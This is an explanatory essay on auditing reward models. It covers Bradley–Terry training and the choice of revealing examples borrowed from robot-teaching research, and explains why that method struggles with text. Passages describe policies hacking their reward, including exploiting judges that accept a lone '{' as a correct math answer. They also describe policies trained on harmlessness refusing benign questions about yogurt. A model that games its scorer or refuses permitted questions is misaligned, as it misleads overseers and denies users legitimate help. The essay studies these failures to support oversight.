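# Choosing Revealing Examples to Audit the Reward Models of Language Models and Agents

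## What a reward model is and what an audit of one must find out

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. To train a language model, developers have it write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to write more of what scored well. The system being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy may be a chatbot that answers a question or an agent that works through a long task. For an agent, the score covers the whole episode.

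The reward model's score decides which habits the policy learns, so an error in the reward model can become an error in everything built on the policy. An audit tries to catch such errors by investigating what a reward model rewards, or what a policy pursues, and whether anyone wants that. The overseer is the person who must make the judgment, or a model standing in for one. Overseers can't look up the answer, because nobody wrote down the network's preferences. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, acknowledges that developers often have no deep understanding of what their reward models are rewarding.

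### From choices to scores

Training a reward model starts with comparisons, in which an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, following the developer's guidelines. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that these choices often mix several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which the reward model has to reduce to one number. The amount of data varies from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to the millions of human judgments that Sodhi and colleagues mention.

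To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for reward models, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

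P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons out of 100. With a difference of 3 it would predict about 95, and with equal scores, 50.

The network is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. If the annotator picked A in the example above, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.31, and the training step raises B's score relative to A's. This procedure uses only which response people chose, not why they chose it. Any feature of the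 text that helps to separate chosen from rejected responses will lower the loss. Correctness may be one such feature, but so may length or a flattering tone.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to each score leaves the predicted probability at 0.73. More generally, adding to every score an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still assign completely different scores, and a poem that scores 4.1 is not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that nobody should read the raw score as an absolute utility.

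In practice, raw reward scores can carry usable information across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, covering 378 prompts, and kept the 30 percent with the highest raw scores. For six reward models, the kept responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score an estimate of the average score for its prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained on pairwise preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee that raw scores carry this information, so an auditor who sorts texts from many prompts into one list is relying on a property that the training didn't require.

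### From scores to behavior

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Many algorithms sample a group of responses to one prompt and compare each score with the group's average. (A per-prompt offset cancels at this step, so it does no harm here.) What the developers are maximizing is, in its usual form,

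average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for drift, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers estimate it by comparing the log-probabilities that the policy and its starting model give to texts the policy has written. If the policy is now ten times as likely as its starting model to write a certain response, the log-probabilities differ by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, so with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.23 points. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting model to raise its score. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still use such a penalty in 2026. The starting model already writes sensible text, and developers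 don't want to lose that in exchange for a higher score, which is only a proxy for what they care about.

The penalty limits the damage a bad score can do, but it doesn't repair the score, so reward hacking can still happen. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where a developer optimizes an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and gets poor performance on the true one. Lambert describes a typical curve in which the score keeps climbing throughout training, while the quality that people wanted rises for a time, peaks and then declines. This differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas a policy that hacks its reward may earn high scores on new prompts too, because it has become better at raising the score instead of the true reward.

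A second scorer can reveal the split. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers divided their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against the first model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness began to refuse questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training score alone would not have exposed the problem, because the reward model used in training scored those refusals highly. A separate harmlessness model that was not used in training gave them low scores.

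### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Reward can also come from a language model acting as a judge, rather than from a network that outputs a single number. The judge reads the response along with a rubric, a set of written criteria, and reasons before giving a grade. Lambert includes a rubric for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some of its items are hard rules, such as that the response must name exactly five artifacts and that each must come from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as using engaging language.

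A plain program can often score mathematics and code. It compares the final answer with a known solution or runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should. Some scoring methods combine a program with a trained model. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a language model to judge whole episodes of a coding agent, giving it a reward of +1 when its yes-or-no verdict agreed with the unit tests and −1 when it didn't.

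A policy trained on rubrics or tests learns from the verdicts, not from the wording of the criteria, so being able to read the criteria helps an auditor less than one might hope. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, examined language models used to check answers to math problems, and several accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Better judges reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even with a stronger judge, graders with the rubric preferred the policy after training, while graders without it preferred the policy before training. Automatic checks fail in the same way, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the check accepts.

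Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims in its subtitle that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) contrasts such work with findings that systematic errors affect the outcome in ways an error rate does not predict. The two positions may disagree less than they seem to. Random errors push the policy in no particular direction and mostly cancel out over many samples, but if errors always favor the same kind of response, the policy can learn to produce it. If that is right, an auditor should care less about how often a scorer is wrong than about whether its mistakes have a pattern.

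Public information about which scorers developers now use is patchy. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has dropped the scalar reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify, and a rubric-guided judge, which it calls a generative reward model, for everything else. The judge is the same network as the policy. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with robust scoring from few human annotations, but the network may also miss flaws in grading that it missed when writing.

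*GLM-5* (2026) describes another Chinese model, whose developers combine rules, trained outcome reward models and language-model judges. They do so because rules are precise but cover little, trained reward models give a steady, efficient signal but are easier for policies to exploit, and judges are harder to exploit but grade less consistently. For agents, they built more than 10,000 environments in which a program can verify success. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and warns that developers often document such criteria only in part.

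The leading American companies publish less, but Sodhi and colleagues call reward models the predominant mechanism of RLHF and treat them as a current concern at OpenAI. Lambert notes that judges still tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on the benchmarks made for comparing the two. Scalar reward models are therefore still in use, though they are no longer the only option. Much of what applies to auditing one also applies to auditing a judge, which is a trained network too and whose grades may depend on things that aren't in its rubric.

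### Three questions for an auditor

Sodhi and colleagues describe a reward model that OpenAI trained on people's comparisons of web pages. The pages in each pair had the same content but different visual presentation. In one pair, the reward model gave a higher score to the page with the stronger layout, even though some of that page's buttons were broken.

An audit must find out what the score depends on. Here, it seems to depend heavily on layout and typography and rather little on whether the buttons work. This is a fact about a mathematical function, so an auditor can in principle establish it without any view on what makes a good web page. Each model has to be audited separately. Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models and found large differences between models trained for similar purposes, including some from the same developer.

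Probing the network can't establish whether the dependence is wanted. The people who compared the pages were judging aesthetics, so the reward model may have learned their preferences accurately. Its insensitivity to broken buttons is a serious fault if a developer plans to train a web-design model on this score alone, but it may not be a fault if a separate test checks the buttons. Sodhi and colleagues propose adding a signal of that kind. The high score for the yogurt refusals seems more clearly wrong, but that judgment also requires a standard from outside the reward model.

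An audit must also find out what a policy trained on the score will do, because the policy may not exploit every flaw. A policy that almost never writes a broken button, for example, may never learn that the score doesn't penalize them. To test this idea, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each kind of worthless answer before training and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. Policies came to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first loophole exploited was the one with the highest product, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6. Policies exploited loopholes only on hard problems, where they seldom earned a reward legitimately.

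These were small policies, and the researchers had to plant the worthless answers in the fine-tuning data because the unmodified model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The exact numbers may not transfer to larger systems, but it is probably still true there that the same reward model can be harmless for one policy and ruinous for another. An auditor therefore needs to study the policy as well as the reward model to predict the harm.

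An overseer has limited time to judge a reward model. The overseer can't assume that the developers have already looked for unwanted preferences, because Fein and colleagues found them in five strong reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, after years of work on removing them. A careful person may get through ten or twenty examples in a sitting, while the reward model will score any text, so it matters which examples the overseer sees. Robotics researchers pick the behaviors from which a person can best infer a robot's objective, but it is not obvious that this works for scores on text. Examples may also not be the right thing to show, since the overseer could spend the same hour on test results, a plain-language description of what the model prefers, or a readout of the network's internal activity.

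## The robot method: choosing behaviors from which a person can infer the objective

A self-driving car on an empty highway keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit whether its designers made it cautious or aggressive, so a passenger could watch for an hour without finding out which. The passenger can learn much more from the few seconds it takes to change lanes with another car in the way, because the self-driving car has to either speed up and merge in front or slow down and merge behind.

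Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, turned this observation into a method. They wanted people to be able to predict what a robot will do in situations where they haven't seen it act. A robot that maximizes a reward function does so in every situation, so a person who understands the objective can predict its behavior in new ones. People do learn a robot's objective from ordinary exposure, but slowly, because in many situations different objectives lead to the same behavior. The researchers therefore proposed a training phase in which the robot shows a few behaviors chosen to reveal its objective. A rough sense of the trade-offs is enough, provided the person can use it to predict behavior; they don't have to be able to write down the reward function.

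Other researchers also summarize a policy with a few clips of it in action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 13 such works, including Huang and colleagues'. Some choose clips using only properties of the policy. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 algorithm, uses the policy's value estimates to find the moments when the choice of action matters most, and shows the seconds around them. Huang and colleagues instead choose a clip by what a person would conclude from it, so they need a model of the person.

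### From weights to examples

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₖφₖ(ξ).

Here ξ is a trajectory, the robot's path through one situation. Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the trajectory such as how close the car comes to other cars, and each θ is the weight on that feature. A single feature can be as complicated as the designer likes, so a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks. In any environment, the robot follows the trajectory that scores highest under its true weights, θ*. The person knows the features, by assumption, but not the weights.

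The observer model, which describes how the person learns, is Bayesian. The person starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each candidate objective, meaning each set of weights that might be the true one, and updates it after every example:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

The factor P(ξ | θ) is how probable the person would find trajectory ξ if the robot had weights θ. An example is informative if it raises the probability of θ*, and the method searches for the list of environments that raises it the most. The search varies only the environment, such as where the other car starts and how fast it drives. The robot then acts according to its reward, so the examples are a selection of its real behavior.

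Huang and colleagues had 21,216 environments, which make more than 10⁴³ possible lists of ten, too many to check. They selected greedily, taking the best single example first and then repeatedly adding whichever example raised the probability most. They stopped at ten examples, or earlier if no addition raised the probability further.

This shortcut is nearly as good as a full search for observers who permanently eliminate candidates. A given example eliminates the same candidates wherever it appears in the list, so it can't eliminate more of the remaining ones late in the list than early on. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns submodularity, and greedy selection does well on problems that have it. The argument requires equal prior probabilities and a fixed set of candidates, and Huang and colleagues make it only for observers who eliminate candidates outright.

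### Two merges

Suppose a car's reward is w times safety plus (1 − w) times time saved. The true value of w is 0.4, but a person watching the car thinks 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely. On an empty road, all four values produce the same driving, so watching it leaves each probability at 1/4.

In a first merge, going ahead of the other car scores 0.3 on safety and 0.9 on time, and going behind scores 0.9 and 0.4. In a second merge with a tighter gap, going ahead scores 0.1 on safety and 0.6 on time, and going behind scores 0.8 and 0.4. The rewards are as follows:

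| w | First merge, ahead | First merge, behind | Second merge, ahead | Second merge, behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The car, with w = 0.4, goes ahead in the first merge. A car with w = 0.6 or 0.8 would have gone behind, so the observer rules those values out and gives 0.2 and 0.4 a probability of 1/2 each. In the second merge the car goes behind. Only a car with w = 0.2 would have gone ahead, so the observer rules that out and is left with 0.4, the true value.

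Greedy selection picks these examples in this order because starting with the first merge raises the probability of the true value of w from 1/4 to 1/2, while starting with the second would raise it only to 1/3. Neither merge is enough alone, because the first shows only that w is fairly low and the second shows only that it isn't very low.

### Observers who can't judge exactly

The observer in this example makes exact inferences. P(ξ | θ) is 1 if the trajectory ξ is the best one under θ, and 0 otherwise. In the second merge, the observer rules out w = 0.2 because, under that candidate, going ahead would have scored 0.50 and going behind 0.48. A passenger is unlikely to notice a difference of 0.02.

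On Huang and colleagues' simulated highway, the method showed only one example when it used the exact model of the observer. Driving paths vary continuously, and the researchers found an environment in which the best path under every wrong candidate objective differed at least slightly from the path the car took. An exact observer could therefore rule out all the wrong candidates from that example alone.

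Their main contribution was a set of observer models that allow for human imprecision. These models use a distance d between the trajectory the person saw and the one that candidate θ would have produced. In some models, the person eliminates θ only if d exceeds a tolerance τ. In others, the person never eliminates a candidate but weights the probability of θ by e^(−λd), where a larger λ means the person is more sensitive to differences between trajectories.

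The researchers tried three distances. The reward-based distance is how much less reward the observed trajectory earns under θ than the best trajectory does. It suits people who find it hard to add up rewards. The Euclidean distance is the average distance over time between the two trajectories' states, such as the car's positions. It suits people who can't tell similar-looking paths apart. The strategy-based distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging behind, and infinite otherwise. Because this distance can only be zero or infinite, eliminating candidates has the same effect as lowering their probability, so the two kinds of update and three distances give five distinct models.

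The choice of observer model changes which examples are worth showing. For an observer who uses the reward-based distance with a tolerance of 0.05, the first merge still rules out w = 0.6 and w = 0.8, but the second rules out nothing more because the distance of 0.02 is within the tolerance. This observer ends up split evenly between 0.2 and 0.4. An observer who lowers probabilities with λ = 10 ends up assigning probability 0.49 to the true value, w = 0.4, and 0.40 to w = 0.2.

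Suppose the second merge instead gives safety 0.1 and time 0.9 for going ahead, and safety 0.9 and time 0.5 for going behind. The car still goes behind, but a car with w = 0.2 would have lost 0.16 by doing so. The tolerant observer is now certain of the true w, and the other observer assigns it a probability of 0.70. An exact observer learns the same from either version, so a designer who assumed exact inference would have no reason to prefer the clearer example.

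Huang and colleagues chose τ and λ without fitting them to human data. For each model, they tried powers of ten and kept the value that led the method to show the largest number of distinct examples, provided that the probability of the true objective rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. This assumes that people can learn the objective but need several examples to do it.

### What people learned on the simulated highway

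Each of the 21,216 environments had three lanes and one other car, whose lane, distance and speed varied. In three kinds of situation, the robot car had to choose between two strategies. When merging, it could go ahead of the other car or behind it. With the other car in front, it could stay back or pass, and with the other car tailgating, it could change lanes or speed up. Most environments involved none of these situations, and in those the other car didn't matter. The reward had five features, and under its true weights the robot car was not overly cautious about keeping its distance.

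The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could say afterward what the car's two possible goals had been. Each person watched examples chosen under one of six observer models, one exact and five approximate. Each person then faced six test situations, two for each kind of forced choice. In each situation, they saw four trajectories, picked the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one.

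The best approximate model combined the Euclidean distance with outright elimination, and people taught with it scored higher than people taught under exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference, even though people taught with them saw more examples. The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence because the researchers chose this model after seeing the scores of all five. Allowing for imprecision seems like it can help, but only if the model assumes the right kind.

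A robot could also let people watch whatever happens. To test this, the researchers showed another group (33 recruits, 28 kept) the car's behavior in eight random environments, as many as in the longest list any of the models had produced. To keep the comparison fair, they drew 1,000 random lists, ranked them by informativeness and used the median one. The best approximate model scored higher than this list, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The single example chosen under exact inference appeared to do worse than the random list. The study therefore did not show that choosing examples helps more than showing random ones, though with fewer than 30 people per group it could have missed a real benefit.

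### Why seeing one strategy misled people

The number of examples people saw did not predict their scores. The correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People did well on a test if they had already seen the car use the strategy that was the right answer. If they had seen only the opposite strategy in that kind of situation, they did worse than people who had seen neither.

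To quantify this, Huang and colleagues counted the examples of the relevant strategy that people had seen. If there were none, they used the negative of the number of examples of the opposite strategy. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with performance. They devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation would probably be weaker for new participants.

A Bayesian observer would not make this mistake. After seeing the first of the two merges above, the observer would still consider w = 0.2 and w = 0.4 equally likely. In the second merge, a car with one of these values would go ahead and a car with the other would go behind, so the observer would give each outcome equal probability. The people in the study, however, tended to conclude that a car they had seen cut in would always cut in. Someone who had seen no merge had no such rule to apply and could simply guess.

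Choosing examples by informativeness alone can cause this problem. Suppose the designer of the merging car had left w = 0.2 off the list of candidates. The first merge would then rule out both remaining rivals, the model would treat the observer as fully certain, and the search would stop. The person would never see the car brake and merge behind, and would probably predict its behavior wrongly the next time a gap was tight.

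Huang and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may partly learn the behavior itself and apply it to new situations without inferring an objective. They may infer an objective from a richer set of features than the model contains. Or they may reason in two stages, first predicting which strategy the car will choose and then which path it will take within that strategy. They would need to have seen each strategy at least once for the first stage.

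Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, provides some direct evidence on how people reason about such examples. Narayan taught people how two robots move around a grid and asked 25 of them to explain their predictions in writing. Fifteen reasoned mostly from rewards and costs, as the Bayesian model assumes, and only two mostly from resemblance to earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned from rewards generally predicted the robot better, but a comparison with only two people is weak evidence. People may also reason from rewards more when writing an explanation than when making a quick judgment about traffic. Narayan's main idea was to show people mistaken robot paths and have them correct the errors, as some mathematics teachers do. In a study that began with 39 people, this brought no significant gain.

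Whatever the explanation, the remedy that Huang and colleagues tried was simple. They added a term for coverage, which here means how many of the car's strategies the examples include:

P(θ* | examples) + λ · (number of strategies shown).

This λ is separate from the one in the observer model. It stays at 0 as long as some new example would noticeably raise the probability of the truth. Once none would, λ switches to 1, and the method adds the most informative example of each strategy that is still missing.

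Another 63 people took part, and the researchers kept 53. Some saw examples from the best approximate model with coverage added, and others saw one random example of each of the eight strategies, including two for situations where the other car doesn't matter. The model with coverage had the highest scores of all and beat the original random list (p = 0.049). Random examples with coverage did not beat that list significantly (p = 0.159).

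The method worked when it combined an observer model with coverage, but the p-value was just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers note that they didn't correct it for multiple comparisons, and they compared a new group with one tested earlier. The coverage finding seems more reliable, because the pattern was strong and has a plausible cause. But coverage was easy to add here only because the car had eight strategies and the researchers could list them.

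### Keeping up with what the person believes

In Huang and colleagues' model, the program draws a set of candidate objectives at the start, and the examples only shift probability among them. If few of the candidates are close to the true objective, later examples can't correct that. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) make this criticism in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their program draws new candidates after each demonstration. (Inverse reinforcement learning is when a person or a machine infers a reward function from behavior.) For each candidate, the program works out what the person would expect the robot to do next. It then shows the behavior that differs most from those expectations, which rules out the largest share of the remaining possibilities.

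Their example is a delivery robot whose objective penalizes mud as much as three moves. In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud. The person learns that mud is penalized, but not how heavily. The person may well expect another detour when the robot reaches a wider stretch that takes four extra moves to avoid. Instead, the robot drives straight through, and this surprise gives the person an upper limit on the penalty.

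The standard calculation doesn't capture what makes this demonstration valuable, because it compares the robot's path only with paths that take one different action and then return to the best policy. One such path avoids the mud at first and then goes through it anyway. No reward function in this setting would favor that path, and a person would be unlikely to imagine it.

In a study with 216 people, the surprising demonstrations helped people predict the best path on hard tests (44 percent correct instead of 37) but hurt on easy tests (83 percent instead of 90). They had no significant effect overall, and people felt the lessons took more effort. The researchers suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected, so an example that is highly informative in the model can still be a poor one to show first.

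The next step was to check what people had understood along the way. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) represents a person's beliefs as a cloud of points, each a possible set of weights. A demonstration divides these points into those whose weights would have produced it and those whose weights would not. Points in the first group keep their relative probability, and points in the second lose more of it the further they lie from the boundary. Because this loss is gradual, the program can correct its estimate if the person did not learn what the demonstration was supposed to teach. It checks this with short tests in which the person predicts the robot's path. After a wrong answer, the program shifts the cloud toward the likely misunderstanding and picks a demonstration to correct it.

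The study had 206 participants and measured regret, the reward lost by following a person's predicted path instead of the best one. Regret was 43 percent lower with this full loop than with a list of demonstrations fixed in advance (0.24 against 0.42), and most of the difference came from the harder of two tasks. The researchers kept the median number of demonstrations and tests equal across groups, but the full loop gave people practice, with corrections, at the task that the final test measured. A middle group, which got tests and corrections but no remedial examples, had a regret of 0.29 and did not differ significantly from either other group. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain came from better-chosen examples.

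A different refinement deals with the list of candidates. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in a short paper collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *ToM4AI 2025*, object that earlier Bayesian methods work only if the true reward is on the list, and that the computation grows with the list's length. They sample possible rewards from a continuous range instead. Each action in a demonstration then earns a score:

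P(action | true reward) / average of P(action | reward) over the sampled rewards.

An action scores high when it is likely under the true reward but unlikely given what the person now believes. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities is the factor by which seeing the action multiplies the probability the person assigns to the true reward. In the merging example, the ratio is 1 for the empty road, 4/3 for the second merge if it is shown first, and 2 for the first merge. The method has the same aim as that of Huang and colleagues but uses a more flexible model of what the person might believe. The evidence so far comes from simulated observers on a small grid, not from people.

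### Questions that reveal what a robot has learned

In all these methods, the robot's objective is already fixed. But many robots are still learning theirs, often by showing a person two behaviors and asking which is better, much as developers collect comparisons for a reward model. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, observed that the person also learns something about the robot from these questions. For example, a robot arm may have learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It might learn the most by asking the person to compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. But a person who sees this pair will think the robot still hasn't understood stacking.

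The researchers describe what the robot has learned by a list z, which holds the average value and the spread of each feature across the behaviors it might now choose. A feature with no spread is one that the robot has settled. The person, in their model, expects questions to resemble that state of knowledge:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²),

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the features across the options in the question. If both options stack the dishes correctly, the person infers that the robot has settled stacking. The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

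information gained about the person's preferences + λ · probability that the person gives to the true z.

In the dish example, this leads to two paths that both end in a proper stack, one that stays low throughout and one that starts high. As answers accumulate, the robot has less left to learn, so the first term shrinks toward zero and the questions increasingly serve to show what the robot has learned.

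In an online study, 50 people watched questions chosen only to be revealing and correctly judged which features the robot was still unsure about. In a later in-person study with ten people, the researchers secretly prevented a robot from learning which cup to pick up. When its questions balanced being revealing with informing the robot, people noticed the gap and also recognized what the robot had learned. When the questions were chosen only to inform the robot, people were unsure about everything, including the preferences it had learned correctly.

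The same ten people also taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions, but people stopped after about six with the balanced questions. With the purely informative ones, they answered all twelve and never declared it ready. An overseer faces much the same decision when judging whether to trust a learned objective. However, ten people is a very small sample, and neither task included a robot that had confidently learned the wrong preference.

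## Why the method breaks down when behaviors are texts

Nobody seems to have published a direct attempt to use chosen examples to show people what a text reward model rewards. The general idea comes from machine teaching, the study of how to pick a small set of examples that will lead a given learner to a given conclusion. *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (2016) applied this idea to topic models, which sort documents by the words that tend to occur together. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) also dealt with language, studying how people use example strings to teach regular expressions, which are formal patterns that a string of characters either matches or doesn't. The learners in such work have an easier task than an overseer would, because they know in advance what form the answer will take.

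*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest for reward models. When a response scores highly but shouldn't, the program looks for the training comparisons responsible. It represents each comparison by the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response, then searches for a set of nearby comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the features of the bad response. Finding the best set is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly), so the program starts with the nearest comparison and adds more until the average fits. But the selected comparisons go to an algorithm that makes the reward model unlearn them. The method has no observer model because no person has to conclude anything from the comparisons.

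Without an experiment to go on, one can still check whether the premises of the robot method hold for text.

| Robot method | Text reward model | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Prompt | Yes, an auditor can write any prompt |
| Trajectory | Response | Yes, though responses vary far more |
| Features the person knows | Properties of the text | No, nobody has the full list |
| Weights | Network parameters | Only in name, since they mean nothing to a person |
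| Candidate objectives to sample | Other parameter settings, or descriptions in words | Only for a list that someone writes |
| Best trajectory | Highest-scoring response | No, but comparisons can replace it |
| Distance between trajectories | Distance between responses | Not without a measure of what readers notice |
| Eight driving strategies | Kinds of response | Only roughly |

The robot car's objective was five weights, and the observer model gave a probability to each candidate set of five. A reward model's objective is also known exactly, but it is a file of perhaps billions of numbers, and no person holds beliefs about those numbers. Sampling them at random, as Huang and colleagues did with the car's weights, would mostly produce networks that score text by no recognizable standard. The program therefore can't search for examples that raise the probability of the true objective until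 somebody restates that objective in terms a person might consider, which is what the audit was supposed to do.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) discusses a similar problem, in which a teacher knows everything about how the target behaves but has no compact description of it. The teacher is a person who knows what information to extract from web pages but can't write the program to do it. That person can still pick good examples and let a machine find the parameters. An audit reverses the roles, so the person has to find the description.

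### The feature nobody listed

Huang and colleagues are right that assuming a linear reward is not a real restriction if the features can be complicated, but this is hard to reconcile with their other assumption, that the person knows the features. Any reward function is linear if its only feature is the function itself, with a weight of 1, but a person who already knew that feature would have nothing left to learn.

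A similar trick works for most reward models, which are linear in the outputs of their final layer, but nobody knows what those thousands of numbers stand for. Researchers can break a network's internal activity into more meaningful components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to label the entries because there were too many to interpret by hand.

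The method can teach a person something only if the reward is roughly linear in features the person can already recognize, which is a substantial restriction. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming linear preferences can distort both the ranking of items and the apparent importance of each criterion. Some preferences may not divide into features at all. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size in general.

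A missing feature does more damage than an inexact formula. Suppose a reward model scores a response on its accuracy and adds 2 if the response contains a quotation. The overseer hasn't thought of quotations and considers only three objectives: accuracy, length, and accuracy plus length. The overseer sees two comparisons, and in both the reward model gives the higher score to the response with the quotation.

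| Comparison | True score | Accuracy | Length | Accuracy plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 4) against (1, 0, 2) | 2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 4 to 2 | 4 to 3 |
| (0, 1, 3) against (1, 0, 2.5) | 2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 2.5 | 3 to 3.5 |

The top comparison rules out accuracy, which would have favored the other response. The bottom one rules out the combination of accuracy and length. The overseer is now certain that the reward model rewards length, even though length has no effect on the score.

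Allowing for noise makes the overseer less certain without providing any more information. If the observer model starts with equal probabilities and uses the Bradley–Terry formula instead of eliminating candidates, it assigns 61 percent to length, 31 percent to accuracy plus length and 8 percent to accuracy. More examples of the same kind would push the probability of length toward 100 percent.

A comparison of (0, 1, 2) with (1, 0, 3) would expose the mistake. The reward model prefers the response with the quotation, 2 to 1, although all three candidates predict that it would prefer the other. This would rule out every candidate and show the overseer that the list was incomplete. But a program that picks examples to separate the listed candidates would give this pair no value, because all three make the same prediction about it.

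Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, analyzed missing features in the case where the learner is a machine. They define a quantity called the teaching risk:

ρ = the largest value of w* · v, over directions v of length at most 1 that the learner can't see.

Here w* is the list of true weights, scaled to length 1. The risk is 0 if everything the learner can't see is irrelevant to the reward, and 1 if the reward depends only on what the learner can't see. In the quotation example, w* is (1, 2, 0)/√5 and the unseen direction is (0, 1, 0), so the risk is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

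They prove that, under some technical conditions, whenever the risk is above zero, truly optimal behavior looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. An overseer who saw enough behavior should therefore find that no candidate reward fits. After ten or twenty examples, though, a wrong candidate may still fit quite well, and the overseer may attribute the exceptions to noise.

Missing features can even make the best behavior a bad example. In an illustration by Haug and colleagues, five cells in a row have rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. A teacher who demonstrates the optimal behavior goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner cannot distinguish this from the same movement at the left-hand end, where the rewards are lowest. Alternating between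 the middle cell and its right-hand neighbor is a safer demonstration, because the worst behavior the learner could confuse with it loses much less reward.

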